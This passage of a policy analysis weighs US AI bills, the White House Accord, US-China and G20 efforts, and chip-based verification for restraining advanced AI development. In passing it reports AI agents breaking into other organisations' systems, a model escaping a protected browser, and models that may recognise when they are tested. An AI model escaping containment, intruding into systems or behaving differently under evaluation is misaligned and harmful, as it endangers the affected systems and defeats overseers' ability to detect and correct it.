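After the summer's break-ins, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote, as Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports. By then they had competition:

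| Bill | Introduced | What developers would have to do | When the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025 | Take part in federal tests | If the developer does not take part |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Publish a framework, undergo audits, report incidents | If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | Keep the ability to shut models down | If a model poses an unacceptable risk |
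| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | Get federal approval before deploying an advanced model | Always, for superintelligence |

The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its duties increase with a developer's size. Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP would have to report critical incidents, which in this bill include any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a framework and a yearly audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess continuously whether they were managing catastrophic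 risk acceptably.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses "acceptably" in an odd sense, requiring whatever precautions make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to cure several diseases could therefore pass with a larger risk of disaster than a less useful one. The bill also lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so, like Aguirre's fixed cap, it would miss increasingly capable models as training methods became more efficient.

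The bill includes safeguards against capture. A verification organisation would have to prove its independence from the AI industry, and it would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate repair. The threat of losing its licence would give the organisation a strong reason to search thoroughly, but also a reason to list every conceivable fault, which could make the serious warnings hard to find among trivial ones.

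The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a power for the commerce secretary to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable on a fresh finding. Ignoring an order could bring fines of up to $10 million a day. Covering internal use is an advance on laws that concentrate on products. But the act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The break-in at Hugging Face fell far short of that threshold, so the secretary would have had to argue in July that something much worse was about to happen.

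The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, revives an idea that California rejected. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), companies earning at least $500 million a year would have to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their most advanced models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the department's power more narrowly, as applying when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. If so, the order could come too late to prevent the first incident.

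Only the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would directly limit what models can do. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)). Casar said it would also ban AI that builds AI (Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026)). The department would supervise developers as they removed dangerous capabilities from existing models, and a court could dissolve a company that broke the law (MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026)).

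The bill defines superintelligence broadly. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria include the ability to get into secured computer systems without authorisation and the ability to speed up AI research. GPT-6 Astra has broken out of a well-protected browser, and Anthropic's models already speed up the company's own research. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban would apply to products already on sale. Developers might also be unable to obey an order to remove such abilities, because filtering and unlearning work poorly on general skills like hacking.

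Other proposals are narrower. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the government's standards institute, NIST, write guidelines for tracking and controlling agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A bill from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards are in place.

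Senators from both parties also discussed a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, notes that it would also override state laws. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported at the end of September that the talks had stalled.

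The hardest remaining question is whether a federal law should replace state laws. Companies would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for catastrophic risk. That would displace much of what California, New York and Illinois have just enacted. Trahan has since been rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and to add audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

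In February the White House opposed a Utah Republican's AI transparency bill, calling it "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). President Trump prefers voluntary measures such as September's White House Accord.

Bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, will be a member of the House. Some Republicans are open to a deal. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But the Democrats' 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 votes that most bills need, and Trump could veto whatever passes. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)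 reports that, as of 4 December, lawmakers had not decided which ideas to put in a final bill.

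## Getting rival companies and countries to keep the same limits

A national law doesn't bind developers in other countries, and a voluntary limit binds only the companies that choose to keep it. With most limits, a company also loses sales or progress if its rivals ignore them. Anthropic gave this as a reason for dropping its promise to pause, and governments make the same argument about each other.

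### Restraint as a game between two companies

Suppose two companies each decide whether to keep their models below an agreed level of ability or exceed it. The invented numbers below show what one company gets in each case, counting both its profits and its share of the danger.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company holds back | 4 | 0 |
| The company races | 3 | 2 |

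A company does best when it and its rival both keep the limits, because then neither builds a system it can't control. It does worst if it alone keeps them, because it loses customers and its rival builds the dangerous system anyway.

If the company thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so holding back is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to catch a hare alone. If the companies trust each other enough, both hold back and neither has a reason to change its mind; otherwise, both race.

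Now suppose racing alone is worth 5, perhaps because the winner would dominate the market. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* however reliable the rival is. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both companies race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both held back. Promises don't solve this, but a fine worth more than 2 for racing would make holding back each company's best choice whatever its rival did. If inspectors caught only half of the offenders, the fine would have to be worth more than 4.

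Larger groups find it harder to cooperate. If five companies decide independently and each is 90% likely to comply, all five comply only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Each company would expect the other four to all comply about 66% of the time, just under two-thirds. If one racer is enough to spoil the agreement, then with the numbers in the table, each company would still do better by racing, even though all five are fairly reliable. Real companies watch each other, however, so one company's public pause can make the others more likely to comply, and one breach can make them all give up.

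In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that AI development may be closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma people often assume it is. (Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The country therefore has good reason to rush if its rival is rushing, but if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk. In that case, if extinction is given a value of 0, rushing is worthwhile only if the country values a world under its own leadership more than 1.8 times as highly as a shared one (0.9 ÷ 0.5).

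This result depends on what the players believe. A government that thinks the danger is negligible would race for even a small advantage, whatever its rival did. Shared evidence about the risk can therefore matter as much as the terms of an agreement.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but did not sign, though he called for an emergency brake less than two weeks later.

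The one-page accord has four layers. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, partly to make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and nobody can enforce it in court. It creates no common auditor and specifies no single way of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). It also sets no limit on ability, so a company could comply while training more capable models as fast as it can. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as pressing ahead,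 projecting optimism and self-policing. This was deliberate. The vice president said on the day of the accord that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

The companies have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. By then they also "aim to" have their board committees meet to review compliance. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but will learn little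 about the auditor's findings unless the company publishes them.

The accord could still develop further, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which lawmakers could later make compulsory. OpenAI also wants to use the accord to start discussing perplexity as a shared measure. But in that discussion the companies would be talking about limits on their own products, which is legally risky.

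### Competition law

Companies that agree with each other to slow down may be breaking the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the EU has a similar rule. If five developers agreed not to release any model above a certain score before July, customers would get weaker products and the companies would face less competition, much as in an ordinary cartel.

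Good motives might not protect companies from antitrust law if they agree on limits. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The court answered that, under the Sherman Act, companies can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. A judge might be more lenient toward a narrow agreement on dangerous AI models than toward a ban on price competition, but companies can't be sure of that in advance.

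Competition law allows a company to pause alone, and it allows rivals to lobby together for a law. Rivals can also usually defend joint work on testing standards more easily than a joint delay, because each can still release what it likes. Amodei's statutory waiting period would avoid conflict with competition law, since companies would be following a law rather than an agreement among themselves. Congress could also exempt safety agreements, but the exemption would have to be narrow, or companies could use safety meetings to fix prices or divide up customers.

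### The US-China talks and the United Nations

The United States and China have the leading AI developers, so a limit that either country rejected would not cover some of the most capable systems. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what developers in either country may build.

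The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power network during a test, Chinese officials might think the US government was attacking. A quick message could explain what had happened and help both sides stop the agents. But the company would have to know that its agents were responsible, and OpenAI was slow to work that out in July.

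China would also have to believe the message. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on AI chips with built-in safeguards, point out that a country reporting rogue behaviour without proof may seem to be trying to scare its rivals into slowing down. They suggest that verifiable records from the data centre where the behaviour happened would make the warning more credible.

The United Nations can contribute shared evidence. Its scientific panel, which examined the summer's incidents, draws on experts from many countries, so governments may accept its conclusions more easily than a rival's warnings. The panel has no power to inspect developers or restrict models. Sam Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. The council can impose obligations on countries, but the United States and China can each veto any that would bind them.

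### Britain's proposed G20 compact

Britain will lead the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. In September, Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted Britain to use the role to act as an honest broker for a global agreement on AI. On 30 November he told Parliament that controlling AI would be the main goal of the presidency, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He hopes leaders will sign a "Manchester compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027.

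International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) lists four safeguards. People would stay in control of AI systems and be able to intervene, developers would disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts would assess how well companies manage those risks, and AI would benefit the public. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Those standards could matter more than the compact's principles, because a specific test can show when a government claims to support human control but has changed nothing.

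Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes that Britain wants countries to agree on how much risk is acceptable while developers build and use advanced models, and isn't trying to stop AI development. So far the compact is only a British proposal, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that it needs the support of the United States and China. Even if G20 leaders sign it, it probably won't be legally binding, because G20 declarations normally aren't.

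Burnham admits the world can't wait for the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could make sudden advances in pretraining research as soon as 2027, so the leaders might sign the compact only after the developments they most want to control have happened. Britain could act sooner, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. Waiting gives up some influence, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and a British law could cover its work there.

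| Effort | Who has agreed | To what | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six US companies and President Trump | Monitoring, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight | Bad publicity, and perhaps a stricter law later |
| US-China channel and dialogue | The two governments | Exchanging information about incidents and holding talks | Either side can complain or leave |
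| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, which appointed it | Assessing the evidence | The panel can report on dangers but can't punish anyone |
| Manchester compact | Nobody yet, as Britain has only proposed it | Human control, disclosure, independent assessment and public benefit | Undecided |

### What inspectors would need to check

Enforcing a limit requires a way to detect violations. Governments that agreed to cap training compute, for example, would have to know where the world's AI chips are, what they are computing, and whether anyone has a secret supply. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists measures that could help and rates how ready the technology is.

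| Readiness | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | No technological obstacle | Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, confirming that a chip factory has shut down, protecting whistleblowers |
| Medium | Much work still to do | Gathering chips in registered data centres, defining thresholds of ability, protecting model parameters from theft |
| Low | No working prototype, and some basic questions still open | Chips that prove their own location, monitoring built into chips, AI auditors |

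These ratings are less optimistic than Anthony Aguirre's claim that today's chips already have the hardware for a first version of such controls. Both can be right, because a chip may contain a secure key long before a foreign government is willing to rely on it. Countries could start with older methods, such as inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But inspectors can easily recognise a missile, whereas the same AI chips can run a permitted model and, hours later, train a forbidden one.

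Barnett and colleagues think a worldwide halt to making new AI chips would be especially easy to verify. The few factories that make them are huge and use a lot of electricity, so rivals could confirm a shutdown with satellite images and power measurements. Barnett and colleagues also think a halt might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips or research, but this seems optimistic. If algorithms became only three times as efficient each year, existing chips would be about 59,000 times as useful for training after ten years. Progress would probably slow without new chips for experiments, but it would have to slow a great deal for the delay to last decades.

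### Chips that both sides could trust

Inspectors could use monitoring built into chips to learn what a data centre is doing without seeing its secrets. Aarne and Petrie describe an AI chip that shares a tamper-resistant case with a second, smaller processor. The smaller processor tracks how people use the chip and can issue signed certificates like those Aguirre suggests. In a stricter version, it also blocks forbidden work.

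Each country would worry that its rival had hidden a back door in the processor's design. The US National Security Agency, for example, has long been suspected of weakening two American encryption standards. Countries could design the processor together and justify every choice to one another. Or each side could supply its own processor, and the device would shut down whenever the two processors gave different results. In an illustration by Aarne and Petrie, this duplication raises the extra cost of security from 5% to 10% of a chip's price, which is probably small compared with the cost of an uncontrolled race.

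Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they examined one in every thousand chips and a government had tampered with 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one altered chip. A secret training run would need many more altered chips than that, so sampling should work well against it. But a government might need only one altered chip to copy a powerful model out of the system, and inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of finding it.

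Aarne and Petrie also work out when two rival powers would have no reason to cheat. Cooperation is worth 1 to each power, winning a race is worth *W*, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. The agreement is stable if:

*W* × (1 − *d*) × *q* < 1

Here *d* is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the chance that the first power to cheat wins it. If *W*, the value of winning, is 1.5 and *d* is 10%, the agreement holds as long as *q* is below 74%. If *W* is 2, the threshold falls to 56%. Quick detection keeps *q* close to 50%, because the other side can respond before the cheater gets far ahead.

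The model probably somewhat overstates how stable agreements would be, because it treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe. A government that expected to survive a defeat would be more tempted to cheat. The two kinds of chip also fail in different ways. If the chips only report what they do, a government that abandons the agreement can immediately use all of its chips for forbidden training. If they block forbidden work, a government that secretly bypasses the block could race ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted.

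### How governments could lose the option

Checking compliance gets harder as chips spread and algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have proposed a treaty to halt the development of more advanced AI. He thinks governments could reverse some of the 15, such as a refusal to admit inspectors, but that others would be almost impossible to undo, including the discovery of better algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

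Inspectors can concentrate on large data centres until a dangerous model exists, because a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model. A few chips are enough to run the model, so once it exists, inspectors may have to watch small clusters everywhere.

Deleting the model would not fully solve this, because nobody could prove to rivals that every copy was gone. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also spreads copies over many chips and saves many versions of the model.

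Better algorithms also weaken any cap on computing power. Barnett cites estimates that algorithms become between 3 and 60 times as efficient each year. A hundredfold gain would take about four years at the lower rate and less than 14 months at the higher one. How long governments have to organise inspections therefore depends heavily on a rate that researchers can't estimate precisely.

Nobody knows in advance how many untracked chips are too many, or what a new model will be able to do, so Barnett concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for a clear signal. Taken alone, this reasoning could justify almost any restriction at any time, since there is never a clear signal. It is persuasive for measures that impose little burden, and most of his recommendations are of this kind. He wants governments to track chips, fund research into monitoring, require developers to report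 their models' abilities, and start exchanging information with rivals.

Two of his recommendations have larger drawbacks. Governments would discourage direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. Governments would also try to keep the number of chip producers small. Both steps make inspection easier, but they give more power to companies and countries that already have a lot of it.

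### Chinese models, open weights and export controls

The strongest open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed American ones by months. That gap limits what American companies can achieve by themselves. If it were eight months, the leading companies could pause development for four months and still be ahead when they resumed, but after a year's pause anyone might be able to download a model better than theirs.

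The followers might take longer than eight months to catch up, because they learn from the leaders' published methods and can train on the outputs of the leaders' models, and a pause would give them less to copy. But algorithms would keep improving. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

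Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is published, so a common limit would have to cover publication as well as training. Developers that publish their models would see this as a much heavier burden than companies that sell access through their own servers would, and Chinese companies would have reason to suspect that the rule mainly protected American ones.

Export controls are meant to preserve the American lead without China's agreement, by restricting its access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. American companies could use a larger lead to spend more time on safety before their rivals caught up, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". However, Folha de Pernambuco reports that Huang admitted to the US Senate that some Nvidia chips had been smuggled despite the controls. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips able to prove their location could expose illegal resale,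 and would let honest buyers in other countries show that they were following the rules.

Export controls can also work against a later agreement. They give China a strong reason to develop its own chip industry, and if it succeeds, inspectors would have more factories to watch. Chips smuggled past the controls are missing from the records that inspectors would rely on. After years of restrictions, Chinese officials might regard a request for inspections as another attempt to hold their country back.

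The United States could instead offer better access to chips in return for monitoring. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons similarly accept inspections in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. Such a bargain would be risky for AI because the chips that run hospital software can also train a frontier model. The monitoring would therefore have to work before the chips arrived.

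### The case against common limits

Trump has made winning the AI race against China a national priority and sees no need for international guardrails. The Associated Press reports that in September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". His concern about China is a serious objection to limits that only American companies keep, but a weaker one to limits that China also keeps and inspectors can check. A president can act quickly in an emergency, but only if somebody tells him about it, and several companies learned of break-ins by their own models months late.

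His administration has also given little money to CAISI, the agency that Amodei suggested could set thresholds. Its budget is roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's. On about $10 million a year, CAISI would struggle to test every leading American model, let alone help verify an agreement with China.

In September, Zuckerberg suggested that the industry doesn't need to slow down together and said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. The delay is good evidence that companies sometimes hold back without an agreement, but they have less reason to do so when the danger falls mostly on other people or a rival is about to overtake them. Zuckerberg is open to some cooperation. He signed the accord and called it a starting point for industry-wide standards.

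Others object that delaying medical advances would lead to more deaths. Carlsmith discusses a calculation by Nick Bostrom, who counts only people alive today and finds that delaying the most advanced systems for more than a few years would rarely be in their interest. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. He therefore thinks another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count.

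He expects the first few years of a pause to meet that standard easily, because researchers would begin with the simplest safety problems. This is plausible, but nobody can measure how much a year of research reduces the risk. The benefit would also be smaller if the pause kept researchers from studying the most capable models. Governments should therefore keep reassessing whether the benefits of another year would outweigh the drawbacks, rather than continue the pause automatically until somebody proves that AI is safe.

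Carlsmith worries more about concentrated power. A single country or international project that controlled all advanced AI could abuse that power, and finding secret research would require more intrusive surveillance than tracking chips. Like Amodei, he worries that authoritarian governments could gain ground during a pause. Unrestrained development also risks concentrating power, so restraint doesn't necessarily make this problem worse. Sunset clauses and several independent oversight bodies could help, though a government that already dominated the arrangement might ignore them.

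He is fairly hopeful about regulation within one country, where an agency can examine each company's safety case and keep its trade secrets confidential. But the same procedure could fail between rival countries. An international agency might need to see how an American model works before approving it, and the US government would assume that the agency's Chinese staff were passing the details to Beijing. The countries could share their secrets, and the leader would lose its advantage, or they could stop all advanced development and have no way to approve more.

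The proposals from OpenAI and Amodei would both face this problem internationally, because they let developers go further once safety has improved. Testing a model's behaviour without revealing how it works might be enough for some decisions, but probably not if the model can detect when it is being tested.

Carlsmith still thinks a large group of countries could use controls on chips to prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years. He doubts they could do it for decades, because research is much harder to watch than data centres. He therefore wants governments to prepare ways to stop development while researchers keep working on safety.
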